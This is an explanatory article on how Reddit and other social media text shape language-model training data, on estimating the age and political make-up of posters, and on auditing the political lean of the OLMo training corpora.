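# Age, group and political bias that language models inherit from social media text, and how developers reduce it by filtering data and fine-tuning

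## How social media text gets into a language model

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, mostly from the web. Because some groups post a great deal and others hardly at all, the people who write on the web don't represent the public as a whole. A model that learns from their writing may pick up their assumptions about old age, their way of describing other groups, or their politics. Developers try to reduce such bias by changing the text the model learns from or by training the model further afterwards.

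Developers train language models on text that includes social media posts. They have also used social media users' links and votes to help choose which other web pages to include.

### The stages of training

A language model learns from a collection of documents called its corpus. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in stretches of text from the corpus. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that its model GPT-2 learned "simply to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text".

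The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the tokens and the vertical bar means "given". Pretraining raises this product for the passages in the corpus. The formula has no term for whether a passage is true, fair or typical of public opinion. If complaints follow "old people are" more often than praise does in the corpus, the model will, other things being equal, give complaints the higher probability. But each prediction also depends on the text that came before. A model learns that forum threads continue differently from encyclopedia articles, so a source that supplies 3 percent of the corpus may have more or less than 3 percent of the influence on a particular answer.

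Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. The training that turns it into an assistant is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example prompts paired with the answers they want. In preference training, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and developers train the assistant to produce more of the preferred kind. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first uses the judgments to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the assistant to produce answers that score higher. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the judgments, without a reward model.

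Developers can intervene at each of these stages. Before pretraining, they choose sources, delete documents, or change how often each source appears. In fine-tuning, they decide who writes the example answers, and in preference training, who judges the answers and under what instructions. A change to the corpus takes effect only when someone pretrains a model on the new version, which is the most expensive step. Post-training costs much less because developers can repeat it on an existing base model. It can also add its own bias, since the people who write and judge answers have opinions too.

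### Posts, links and filters

Social media text enters a language model most directly when the training corpus includes posts. The usual example is Reddit, a site where users share links and comments in topic-based communities (subreddits) and vote posts up or down. Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a Reddit portion that makes up a small share of its tokens, roughly 3 percent. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web. The 3 percent excludes any forum and blog text in the crawled pages, so the total share of social media, broadly defined, could be higher.

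Reddit has had a much larger influence on the selection of other text, beginning with GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted text on as many subjects as possible. Common Crawl had plenty, but much of what they sampled was unintelligible, and paying people to filter a full web crawl would have cost too much. Instead, they scraped every outbound link on Reddit with at least 3 karma (Reddit's score of votes), which they took as a sign that other users had found the page interesting, educational "or just funny". They extracted text from the resulting 45 million links, left out links from after December 2017, removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, and did some further cleaning. The final dataset, WebText, contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

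Reddit starts each submission at one point, so a linked page needed only two net upvotes to meet the threshold for the corpus. *WebText Background*, from the later rebuild OpenWebText2, nonetheless describes the votes as the key innovation because they gave Reddit "decentralized curation by design".

WebText contains pages that Reddit users linked to, which other people wrote, often for different readers. For example, a 20-year-old student may have linked to an article by a 60-year-old newspaper columnist. Reddit users' age and politics therefore affect the corpus through the pages they choose. If voters in large subreddits upvote one magazine's coverage of a strike and ignore another's, the corpus will include only the first magazine's coverage.

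Outside researchers rebuilt the collection by the same rule and released it as OpenWebText, which let others apply the method. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and their training data, and lists GPT-3, Mamba and MPT-7B among the models whose developers used this general type of seeding to select web documents.

With GPT-3, Reddit users' votes also influenced the selection of pages that had never been posted on Reddit. OpenAI trained a quality filter using a sample of good text that combined Reddit-selected pages with Wikipedia and books. The filter compared each crawled page with that sample and discarded those that differed too much. Whether it kept a gardening page from a village website, for example, depended partly on how closely the wording matched pages that Reddit users had upvoted.

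Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several filters over samples of Common Crawl and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. A filter modelled on WebText removed between 33 and 45 percent of the mentions, depending on the group the people belonged to, while one modelled on Wikipedia removed between 11 and 17 percent. The experiment tracked named people rather than opinions, so it cannot show a political effect. It does show that a platform can contribute little of the text itself and still affect whether much of the other text is kept.

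It is hard to say how much of this holds for the newest commercial models. In the same survey, Stranisci and Hardmeier list GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 among the models whose reports do not mention any strategy for filtering harmful content, and they describe a general trend toward disclosing less. Outsiders can trace the influence of Reddit's voters on GPT-2, GPT-3 and the open models, but mostly have to infer it for the leading closed models.

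### Licensed and in-house posts

Developers used to take platform text without paying for it, and some still do, but Reddit now sells access. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the company announced an expanded partnership with Google in 2024, reportedly worth $60 million a year, and a similar deal with OpenAI later that year. Reddit has more than 27 billion posts and comments to sell access to. It still earns far more from advertising. All other revenue, including data licensing, came to $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 5 percent of the total.

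The future of these deals looked uncertain during 2026. In July, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) relayed reports that Reddit would not extend the agreement under which Google trains on its content. In August, Reddit's shares had their worst fall ever after the company announced no new licences, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). By the end of October Reddit was still committed to licensing in general, Fischer reports, but it was also preparing to show most of its content only to logged-in users, partly to keep out bots that copy posts without permission. Readers arriving from a search engine or a shared link would still see the page they came for. Reddit planned to start testing the change outside the United States before the end of the year.

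If the login wall works, new Reddit text will reach mainly the developers who pay for it. The wall will not affect copies of past posts in corpora that developers have already assembled, and the end of a licence does not by itself remove anything from a model's weights.

Reddit is also suing Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which it accuses of using bots to copy posts for training without a licence. Anthropic tried to have a federal court hear the case as a copyright dispute. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to a California state court in March 2026, because Reddit's five claims concern matters such as breach of its user agreement and misuse of its servers. She did not rule on whether those claims are valid. The type of claim matters because fair use, which has helped AI companies in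 lawsuits over books, is a defence to copyright claims but not to contract claims.

Two developers, Meta and xAI, do not need a licence because their platforms are under the same ownership. Meta trains its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and xAI trains its chatbot Grok on posts from X. Neither company publishes its training data, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of it these posts make up.

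### Training and live search

A chatbot can use social media text without having been trained on it. When a search feature is on, software around the model sends a query to a search engine, fetches some pages and adds their text to the prompt, and the model uses that text to write its answer. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has learned nothing from the exchange when it answers the next user.

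Reddit figures heavily in this second kind of reading. Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* cites research by Profound, a marketing platform, which found Reddit to be a top source for ChatGPT, the AI search engine Perplexity and the AI Overviews above Google's search results. Findings like this are evidence about search, though people sometimes quote them as evidence about training data. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) lists the two separately among the ways AI has upset the economics of the open web: AI answers on the search page draw visitors away from a site, while training on scraped posts takes its content, often without payment.

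A developer trying to reduce bias could delete every Reddit comment from the training data and still release a chatbot that regularly quotes Reddit, because it finds the comments through web search. A tester who wants to know what a model learned in training should switch search off, then test again with search on if the public will use the product that way.

Reddit is suing SerpApi, a data-scraping company, which it accuses of taking Reddit content to sell to Perplexity as training material, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. SerpApi allegedly took the posts from Google's search results, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). On July 31, 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan let most of the case proceed but did not decide whether the accusation is true.

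### Skew, lean, error and abuse

"Bias" covers several faults in a corpus, and fixing one may not fix the others. One of these faults is demographic skew, a difference between the make-up of a platform's users or authors and that of the population. A forum where most contributors are men under thirty has a demographic skew even if they only discuss bicycle repair.

Political lean is a consistent tilt of text or answers toward one side of a political question. The term does not imply that either side is right. Skew in the age and sex of a platform's users may cause lean, since both correlate with political opinion to some degree, but one does not prove the other. A platform with a representative membership could still lean if one side posted more.

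Bias is different from factual error. An article on rent control that lists only the harms is biased even if it describes each one accurately, while a wrong date for a battle is an error that favours nobody. Bias is also different from offensive language. A toxicity classifier, which scores text for abuse or offence, will flag a slur but not a polite essay arguing that old people should lose the vote. A developer who removes abuse from a corpus has therefore not shown that the remaining text is balanced.

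### The Stochastic Parrots argument

Much of the present concern goes back to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which disputes the assumption that a corpus drawn from something as large as the internet must represent everyone. The "parrots" are language models, which the paper describes as stringing words together by probability without access to their meaning. In discussing social media, the paper follows text from the person who writes it to the finished corpus and describes how each step leaves some people out.

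Text from the internet overrepresents young people and people in rich countries because they are online more. The choice of sites can skew it further. GPT-2's developers used web pages linked from Reddit, and Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. They also cite surveys in which women and girls make up between 8.8 and 15 percent of Wikipedia editors. Harassment and uneven moderation push other people off platforms. Bender and colleagues point to cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left up the accounts that sent the threats. People who feel welcome keep posting and shape the platform to suit themselves, which makes it less welcoming to everyone else.

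People who leave a platform may form communities elsewhere, but crawlers find pages by following links and are likely to miss small communities. Bender and colleagues give the example of older adults in the United States and Britain who write blogs analysing and opposing ageism. Few other sites link to these blogs, so a corpus is less likely to include them than better-connected ones. Finally, developers filter the text they have collected. Bender and colleagues note that nobody had measured what else GPT-3's quality filter discarded along with the gibberish, and that filtering with lists of banned words, mostly sexual ones, also removes pages from sites built by and for gay and transgender people.

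"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that web corpora overrepresent dominant views, and that in English these include white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views beyond their prevalence in the population. It recommends choosing training text deliberately, budgeting for documentation from the start, and collecting no more text than can be documented within that budget.

The paper's account of how people are left out of a corpus is persuasive, and the WebText procedure fits it closely. Its conclusion about views is less well supported, because it relies on evidence about platforms. The paper doesn't count the viewpoints in a corpus or compare models trained on different data mixtures. It does cite counts for GPT-2's training data, 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned subreddits, but these bear on factual error and abuse, not political lean. The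 fact that most users were young men also doesn't show, without further evidence, which opinions they upvoted.

The Reddit percentages also need care because they come from a 2016 survey. It suits WebText, whose links stop in 2017, much better than a model from 2026, since Reddit has grown considerably. The survey also describes people who use Reddit, who are a larger group than those who post or vote there and a different group from the people who wrote the linked pages.

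## Estimating who wrote the text

Most people who use a platform write very little of its text. To get from users to text, a developer needs three numbers for each group: how many of its members use the platform (n), how many posts the average member writes (r), and how long the average post is (ℓ). The group's share of the text is then

share of group g = (n_g × r_g × ℓ_g) ÷ (the sum of n × r × ℓ over all groups)

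Suppose a forum has 80 young users who each write one post a month and 20 older users who each write eight, and all the posts are the same length. Young users make up 80 percent of the forum, but older users write 160 of the 240 monthly posts, or two thirds of the text.

### Users

The polling organisation Pew Research Center asks American adults every year which social media platforms they use. *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports on a survey of 5,022 adults in which people under 30 were especially likely to use Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit. About four in ten college graduates used Reddit, compared with 15 percent of adults with a high school diploma or less. The next survey, of 5,511 adults, found much the same pattern (*Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026*, Pew Research Center, 2026). The table gives the percentage of each group who said in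 2026 that they ever use a platform. The party columns include people who lean toward a party.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | High school or less | College graduate | Republican | Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 69 | 78 | 71 | 59 | 67 | 70 | 74 | 68 |
| Instagram | 79 | 64 | 41 | 21 | 42 | 59 | 47 | 56 |
| TikTok | 65 | 45 | 31 | 11 | 43 | 28 | 33 | 42 |
| Snapchat | 56 | 33 | 13 | 4 | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
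| Reddit | 40 | 35 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 20 | 32 |
| X | 31 | 20 | 17 | 7 | 14 | 22 | 20 | 19 |

These are rates of use within each group, which people easily mistake for the make-up of the platform. Estimating the make-up requires weighting each rate by the group's share of the population. Roughly 20 percent of American adults are under 30, 34 percent are 30 to 49, 24 percent are 50 to 64, and 22 percent are 65 or over. With these weights, about 31 percent of Reddit's adult users are under 30, 47 percent are 30 to 49, 17 percent are 50 to 64, and 5 percent are 65 or over. About 53 percent are men, since 27 percent of men and 23 percent of women use the site.

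Bender and colleagues cited 2016 figures in which 64 percent of Reddit users were under 30 and 67 percent were men. Those figures no longer describe the site's users, though changes in Pew's survey methods make the comparison rough. Old people and people without a degree are still underrepresented, and Democrats are still overrepresented. If the two parties are about equal in size, Democrats make up about 62 percent of the Reddit users who favour either one.

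Small changes from year to year are less reliable. The 2025 survey included only 480 people under 30, which gives a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points for that group. Pew also asks only whether people ever use Reddit, so someone who reads one thread a month counts the same as someone who comments all day. Axios nevertheless described roughly half of young adults as using Reddit "regularly" in 2025. The survey also leaves out everyone under 18, although teenagers write on Reddit too, and r/teenagers is one of its large communities.

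The political makeup of a platform's users can change faster than their age makeup. In 2023, 26 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans used X (formerly Twitter). Gottfried and Park found that by 2025 the order had reversed, with 24 percent of Republicans and 19 percent of Democrats using it. In 2026 the two shares were equal.

### Posters

The clearest evidence that a survey of users can mislead also comes from Twitter. For *Politics on Twitter*, Pew Research Center collected every public tweet that 942 American adults posted between May 2020 and May 2021, 959,254 in all. The participants belonged to a representative panel and had volunteered their account names. A classifier estimated that 33 percent of the tweets were political.

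People aged 50 and over made up around a quarter of the users but produced 78 percent of the political tweets. The difference per head is even larger than it looks:

- aged 50 and over: 78 ÷ 25 = 3.12
- under 50: 22 ÷ 75 = 0.29
- ratio: 3.12 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 11

So the average older user posted about 11 times as many political tweets as the average younger one. This is partly because older users tweeted more overall. They produced 55 percent of all tweets, which by the same calculation is about 3.7 times as many per person. The remaining factor of roughly three comes from the larger share of their tweets that were political. That share was 36 percent for the median user over 50 and 7 percent for the median younger user.

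A developer who knew only that Twitter's users were fairly young would therefore have guessed wrong about who wrote its political text. Women, graduates and Democrats also each produced at least 70 percent of it. The median user posted only three political tweets during the period, while a quarter of users produced 99 percent of all political tweets.

That concentration is also a weakness of the study. A quarter of 942 is about 235 people, and a few very busy accounts among them could noticeably change the age figures. The count also includes retweets, so some of the 78 percent is text that older users retweeted but did not write. Removing duplicates from a corpus would delete many of those copies and change the percentages again.

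Pew's work includes no comparable count by age for Reddit. Applying the factor of 11 from Twitter to Reddit would be a mistake, because Reddit's older users may or may not post as much as Twitter's did. How much they post needs to be checked separately.

### Partisans and the date of collection

*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2026) makes the same separation for party. The data come from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US citizens that interviewed 7,449 people after the 2020 election and 4,964 after the 2024 election. Törnberg defined the partisan balance of Twitter and Facebook as the percentage who voted Democratic minus the percentage who voted Republican. He calculated it first by counting every user equally, then by giving more weight to people who visit often, and finally by giving more weight to people who often post about politics.

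In 2020, Democrats' share of posts on Twitter was about 56 points higher than Republicans'. By 2024, Republicans led by around 17 points, a swing of about 73. Users still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024 when each was counted equally. The swing happened because Democrats who stayed on the site largely stopped posting, while Republicans kept posting at a fairly steady rate. The balance on Facebook changed much less.

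The size of the swing is uncertain because respondents reported their own habits in broad categories. Everyone who said they posted several times a day received the same weight of 20, whether they posted three times a day or three hundred. If the heaviest posters in that group differ in politics from the rest, the real balance of the text could differ noticeably from these estimates. The direction of the swing is much more certain, since it fits both the drop in Democratic use in Pew's surveys and the timing of the platform's change of ownership and name.

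The collection date of a corpus can thus matter as much as the choice of platform. Political tweets collected in 2020 came mostly from Democrats, while those collected in 2024 came mostly from Republicans. Pooling the two years would not cancel the lean. Political posting on the site fell by nearly half in between, so a complete archive of both years would contain about two political posts from 2020 for each one from 2024. The pooled text would lean Democratic by (2 × 56 − 17) ÷ 3, or about 32 points, even though the 2024 text leaned Republican.

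Waller and Anderson (2021), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, studied Reddit comments from 2005 to 2018 and found that polarization rose sharply around the 2016 election. The rise was entirely due to activity on the right and came disproportionately from people who were new to Reddit or its political communities. Existing users had mostly not become more extreme. A corpus that stops in 2015 misses these newcomers, while the links used for GPT-2 run to the end of 2017 and so come partly from the period when they were active.

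Törnberg also compared how often respondents posted about politics with how warmly they rated each party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those with a wider gap between their two ratings, a measure known as affective polarization, posted more often. Posting fell in every group between 2020 and 2024, but the link with affective polarization grew steeper, particularly on X. This correlation doesn't show whether hostility makes people post or posting makes them hostile. Either way, a corpus with equal numbers of posts from Democrats and Republicans would still contain few from people who feel lukewarm about both parties, although such people are common in the population.

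### Anonymous authors

Pew and Törnberg could ask people how old they were and how they voted. Most Reddit users write under invented names and have never answered a survey, so researchers have to infer users' traits from what they do on the site.

One approach starts from users who describe themselves. In *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025) searched Reddit comments and submissions from 2016 to 2020 for phrases such as "I'm a registered democrat", and for abbreviations such as "F27" or "20M" next to words like "I" or "my". They collected more than 850,000 declarations. After removing bots and people who contradicted themselves, they had a year of birth for about 401,000 users and a sex for about 403,000, but a party for only 6,118.

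They then trained models to predict these traits from the communities in which a user had posted, ignoring the words. The simplest good model was naive Bayes, which adds up evidence from each community:

log odds(A : B) = log(P(A) ÷ P(B)) + Σ x_j × log(θ_jA ÷ θ_jB)

Here A and B are the two groups, such as older and younger users, x_j is the number of times the person posted in community j, and θ_jA is the share of group A's posts made there. If a woodworking forum receives 2 in every 1,000 posts by older users and 1 in every 1,000 by younger ones, each post there doubles the odds that the writer is older. Ten posts multiply the odds by 1,024, which is too much because the formula treats ten posts by the same person as independent evidence. Cinus and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores so that they could be used as probabilities.

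Waller and Anderson's method does not rely on users declaring their traits. They used 5.1 billion comments to place about 10,000 communities in a mathematical space, where two communities are close if many of the same people comment in both. To find a political direction, they started with the difference in position from r/democrats to r/Conservative, added nine similar pairs that the software found, and averaged the ten differences. A community's position along that direction is its partisan score. They built an age direction from r/teenagers and r/RedditForGrownups, and a gender direction from r/AskMen and r/AskWomen.

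The scores agree well with some outside facts and less well with others. Gender scores for communities about an occupation correlated at 0.89 with the sex ratio of people in that job. For partisan communities that state their side, the correlation between score and side was 0.92. The scores of city communities correlated at only 0.39 with the 2016 presidential vote in those cities, so they accounted for about 15 percent of the variation. The method works best on the most obviously political communities and less well on ordinary local forums, where developers need more help.

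Cinus and colleagues tested both approaches on users who had declared their traits. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Naive Bayes scored 0.74 for age, 0.80 for sex and 0.71 for party, while Waller and Anderson's scores reached 0.63, 0.67 and 0.67. The comparison is slightly unfair to Waller and Anderson, who warn that their scores measure a community's social associations and not the traits of individuals, but it is a fair test of the many later studies that used the scores to label individuals.

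Someone auditing a corpus usually needs to know only what share of its authors belong to a group, not which group each author belongs to. Estimating that share is called quantification. Counting a model's guesses gives a biased estimate, but it can be corrected if the model's error rates are known. Suppose a model labels 70 percent of women and 20 percent of men as women. If it labels 45 percent of a forum's authors as women, the true share is (0.45 − 0.20) ÷ (0.70 − 0.20), or 50 percent. After a correction of this kind, Cinus and colleagues' naive Bayes estimates were off by an average of 11 percentage points for sex, 14 for age and 18 for party.

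A typical error of 18 points could hide Reddit's Democratic lean or double it, since Pew's figures put Democrats about 12 points above an even split among the site's partisan users. Researchers who cannot find declarations can instead label people by their activity in a few telltale communities, but this raised naive Bayes's average error for party to 41 points. Only one of the more complex models stayed below 20.

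The age estimates are limited in a different way, because the models only sort users into those born before and after the sample's median year. An "old" user is therefore someone older than a typical Reddit user who gives an age, and could be 30. The estimates are of almost no use to a developer worried about the absence of people over 65.

The accuracy figures also may not apply to users who don't declare their traits. People who announce that they are registered Republicans probably care more about politics than the average Republican, and their choice of communities probably makes their party easier to predict. Cinus and colleagues acknowledge that users who declare their traits tend to be active in a narrower range of communities. Accuracy could well be lower for people who never mention their politics, and nobody can check without asking them. The clues also go out of date. Two of the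 strongest for party were r/The_Donald and r/SandersForPresident, which belong to particular election campaigns.

Waller and Anderson found that Reddit communities with younger members tended to lean right (a correlation of −0.37), although young Americans mostly vote for Democrats, so inferring writers' politics from their age would be unreliable. Among the right-wing communities, 26 percent were young and 3 percent old. Over the whole period, 35 percent of political activity, measured in comments, took place left of centre, 22 percent right of centre and 43 percent in the centre. These figures describe communities and count comments regardless of length, so a forum of long essays would fill more of a corpus than its share of comments.

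Inferring people's age or politics from their text carries a privacy risk. The people in the training data chose to reveal their age or party, but the model is then used to guess these traits for millions who did not. A list of pseudonymous accounts labelled by politics could harm the account holders if it were leaked or passed to someone else. Cinus and colleagues recommend quantification partly for this reason. A developer can estimate the share of each group in a community, keep those estimates, and delete the scores for individuals. This also makes wrong guesses about individuals matter less.

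### Votes and deletions

Knowing exactly who posted on a platform is not enough to determine who wrote the corpus, because some posts never reach it. Moderators remove comments, platforms close communities, and developers may keep only text that earned enough votes, as OpenAI did with the links for GPT-2. Suppose left-leaning users write 600 comments in a forum and right-leaning users write 400. If half of the first group's comments and a quarter of the second's pass a vote threshold, 300 and 100 remain, and the left-leaning users' share rises from 60 to 75 percent.

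Those survival rates are invented, and real ones would differ between communities. In a conservative forum, the advantage would presumably be reversed. Cinus and colleagues and Waller and Anderson measured where people comment, regardless of votes, so their estimates apply to the text before this selection. The effect of removal also depends on when the text was collected. Reddit closed r/The_Donald in 2020, so a corpus includes its comments only if the developer used a copy of the site from before then.

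### Outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence is American. Pew surveys adults in the United States, and Törnberg's data cover only US citizens. The Reddit studies include commenters from anywhere but sort them by American politics. Cinus and colleagues looked for declared Democrats and Republicans, and Waller and Anderson's political direction begins with two American forums. Their method still places a Canadian who posts in r/Toronto between those two poles, though that position may have little to do with how the person votes. A developer who wants to know whether a corpus underrepresents pensioners in Britain or conservatives in India has no ready figure for users, let alone for posts or volume of text.

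## Measuring the political content of a corpus

Finding out which way a corpus leans politically requires reading a sample of its text, because estimates of who posts on a platform do not show which opinions the text contains. The samples are so large that a language model usually reads them instead of a person.

The most complete public measurement is an audit of the training data for OLMo 2, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data for each training stage. The auditors took a random sample of documents and used a classifier to label each one left, right or neutral. They also traced the political documents to their source sites, scored the documents' stances on eight policy issues, and compared them with the models' answers. They later repeated the work on OLMo 3 with newer classifiers.

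### Drawing the sample

OLMo 2's main pretraining mix, a version of Dolma, takes up 22.4 terabytes. Reservoir sampling is a standard way to draw a random sample from a collection too big to load at once. A program fills the sample with the first k documents, then reads the rest one at a time. It adds the i-th document with probability k ÷ i, replacing a randomly chosen document already in the sample. At the end, every document in the collection is equally likely to be in the sample.

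The table gives the auditors' results for OLMo 2. Dolmino is a smaller mix for the last part of pretraining.

| Data | Documents sampled | Left | Right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 299,915 | 12,790 (4.2%) | 4,644 (1.5%) | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | 200,000 | 10,537 (5.2%) | 3,374 (1.6%) | 3.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 193,447 | 2,863 (1.5%) | 242 (0.1%) | 11.8 |
| Preference training | 313,609 | 5,792 (1.8%) | 920 (0.3%) | 6.3 |

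Sampling error is small in the pretraining figures. With about 300,000 documents, the margin of error on Dolma's 4.2 percent is less than 0.1 percentage points. But the fine-tuning sample contains only 242 right-leaning documents, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 10 to 13.5, even if every label is correct.

Document counts ignore length, so someone who wants the political share of the text should weight each document by its number of tokens. If the developer repeats some sources during training, the weights should also reflect the repetition.

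### Labelling the documents

For OLMo 2, the auditors prompted Llama 3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to judge each document by its partisan language, its agreement with progressive or conservative policies, and how one-sided it was. They had tried five prompts on each of three large models, using 900 news articles that people had already labelled, and this model and prompt did best, with 74 percent correct. On the full set of 4,434 labelled articles, the model classified 75 percent correctly, including 66 percent of the left-leaning articles and 66 percent of the right-leaning ones.

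Labelling individual articles is expensive, so many researchers give every article the label of its outlet. In *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025) tested whether models trained to predict bias could also predict the source, and whether their predictions changed when an article contained a pattern typical of an outlet from the other side. All the existing models tended to predict the source. Such a classifier has learned to recognise a newspaper's house style, which doesn't help it classify a blog it has never seen.

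Party names can also bias large models that work from a prompt. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated with language models an experiment first run on human coders. The party named with a political statement affected whether the models judged it positive, negative or neutral. Human coders had shown this bias only with extreme parties, but the models also showed it with centre-left and centre-right parties. An auditor can check for this bias by replacing party names with placeholders in a few thousand documents and classifying them again. If many labels change, the classifier was relying on the names.

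A classifier can label a document's politics by its topic rather than its stance. In the OLMo 3 data, documents labelled left were more often about minority rights, renewable energy or affordable housing, and documents labelled right were more often about taxation, Christianity or guns. A neutral report on a gay rights organisation may be labelled left because of its subject.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

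The OLMo 2 classifier's errors skew left, as does the result. It misclassified 14.1 percent of the neutral validation articles as left and 5.5 percent as right, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. The left-to-right ratios for the pretraining data, 2.8 and 3.1, are not much higher.

Suppose that 30 percent of Dolma's documents resembled the neutral news articles, that the rest were obviously not political, and that nothing in the corpus leaned either way. The classifier would still have produced these labels:

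- left: 0.30 × 14.1 = 4.2 percent
- right: 0.30 × 5.5 = 1.7 percent

The auditors found 4.2 and 1.5 percent. A corpus with no lean at all could therefore have given almost the same result.

Correcting for known error rates, as Cinus and colleagues did with Reddit users, does not give a usable estimate of the share of left-leaning documents in Dolma. If nearly all of Dolma is neutral, an error rate of 14.1 percent would give about 14 percent of documents a left label. Only 4.2 percent received one, so the corrected share is negative. Error rates measured on news do not carry over to the rest of the web, where pages such as recipes are unlikely to be mistaken for political writing.

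A better correction uses human labels for documents from the corpus itself. Suppose people check several hundred documents from each of the classifier's three groups. They find that 60 percent of those labelled left really lean left, along with 5 percent of those labelled right and 0.5 percent of those labelled neutral. These percentages are invented, but with Dolma's observed shares they would give

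true left share = 4.2 × 0.60 + 1.5 × 0.05 + 94.3 × 0.005 = 3.1 percent

The last term contributes almost half a percentage point, because even a tiny miss rate means many missed documents in such a large group. The same sum for right-leaning documents gives the other number in the ratio.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that errors are not the whole explanation. One is that 30 percent is probably too high. When the auditors sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, only 658 were mainly about government and elections, while casual conversation, programming and arithmetic were all more common. The sample is only a rough guide, because it mixed pretraining data with fine-tuning data and because other kinds of news can also confuse a classifier.

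The auditors also counted documents from news outlets whose lean was already known, a method that does not require reading the text. After weighting, left-leaning outlets supplied 59 percent of the partisan total in Dolma, 65 percent in Dolmino, and 62 percent in RefinedWeb, a filtered web crawl used to train the Falcon models. The raw counts were much more lopsided (2,624 left-leaning documents to 486 right-leaning in Dolma), so the result depends heavily on the weights. The method may also not be a fully independent check on the classifier. If Llama recognised outlets by their style, as Chun and colleagues' models did, the two methods would agree partly because both were identifying outlets.

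The repeat on OLMo 3 used a classifier with different faults. It missed about half of the left-leaning validation articles but only 27 percent of the right-leaning ones, which would make a left lean look smaller. It still found 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the pretraining corpora. Together with the outlet count, this makes it likely that pretraining data leans left, though probably less than the first ratios of about 3 to 1 suggested.

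The same errors cannot explain the lean in the fine-tuning data, since a mistake rate of 2.6 to 1 cannot produce a ratio of 12 to 1. For OLMo 3 the ratio was lower, about 6 to 1 in supervised fine-tuning and 4.5 to 1 in preference training, but still well above the pretraining figures. The weakness of these measurements is that the auditors validated both classifiers on news articles, while the fine-tuning data consists of prompts and answers. Common topics among its political documents include stereotypes, respect and harmful requests. Many of these documents presumably teach an assistant to decline requests for demeaning jokes. People can disagree about whether such a refusal is left-leaning or just polite, so a developer should read a few dozen of them before trying to rebalance the data.

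### Blogs and news sites

Much of the political text in the pretraining data came from blogs and news sites. The original Dolma included a small Reddit portion, but the auditors' inventory of sources lists no Reddit data for OLMo 2. The crawled pages will have included some forum threads, and social media users may have influenced which pages a filter kept. Even so, most of the political lean cannot come from social media posts, and deleting every such post would probably not remove it.

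The mix of news sources is also changing, because publishers can ask crawlers not to collect their pages. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examines the crawler instructions of 3,668 news outlets. It finds that 58.0 percent of politically neutral outlets disallowed GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning outlets and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4 percent disallowed it, compared with 3.7 percent of those rated low.

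Suppose a corpus would contain 50 neutral, 30 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning news articles if no outlets blocked crawlers. Suppose also that blocking leaves about 21 neutral, 24 left-leaning and 19 right-leaning articles. The left's share of the partisan articles falls from 60 to 56 percent, but partisan articles grow from half of the total to two thirds. An auditor who reported only the ratio of left to right would see a slight improvement and miss the loss of neutral news. The calculation assumes that the blocks work and that outlets that use them publish as much as those that don't.

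### Scoring stances on issues

A left or right label is a summary, and a document can be left-wing on pensions and right-wing on immigration. The auditors therefore also classified the political documents as supporting, opposing or taking no clear position on each of eight policy issues. A convenient score for a corpus's stance on an issue is

stance = (S − O) ÷ (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. The score runs from −1, when every document with a position opposes the policy, to 1, when every one supports it.

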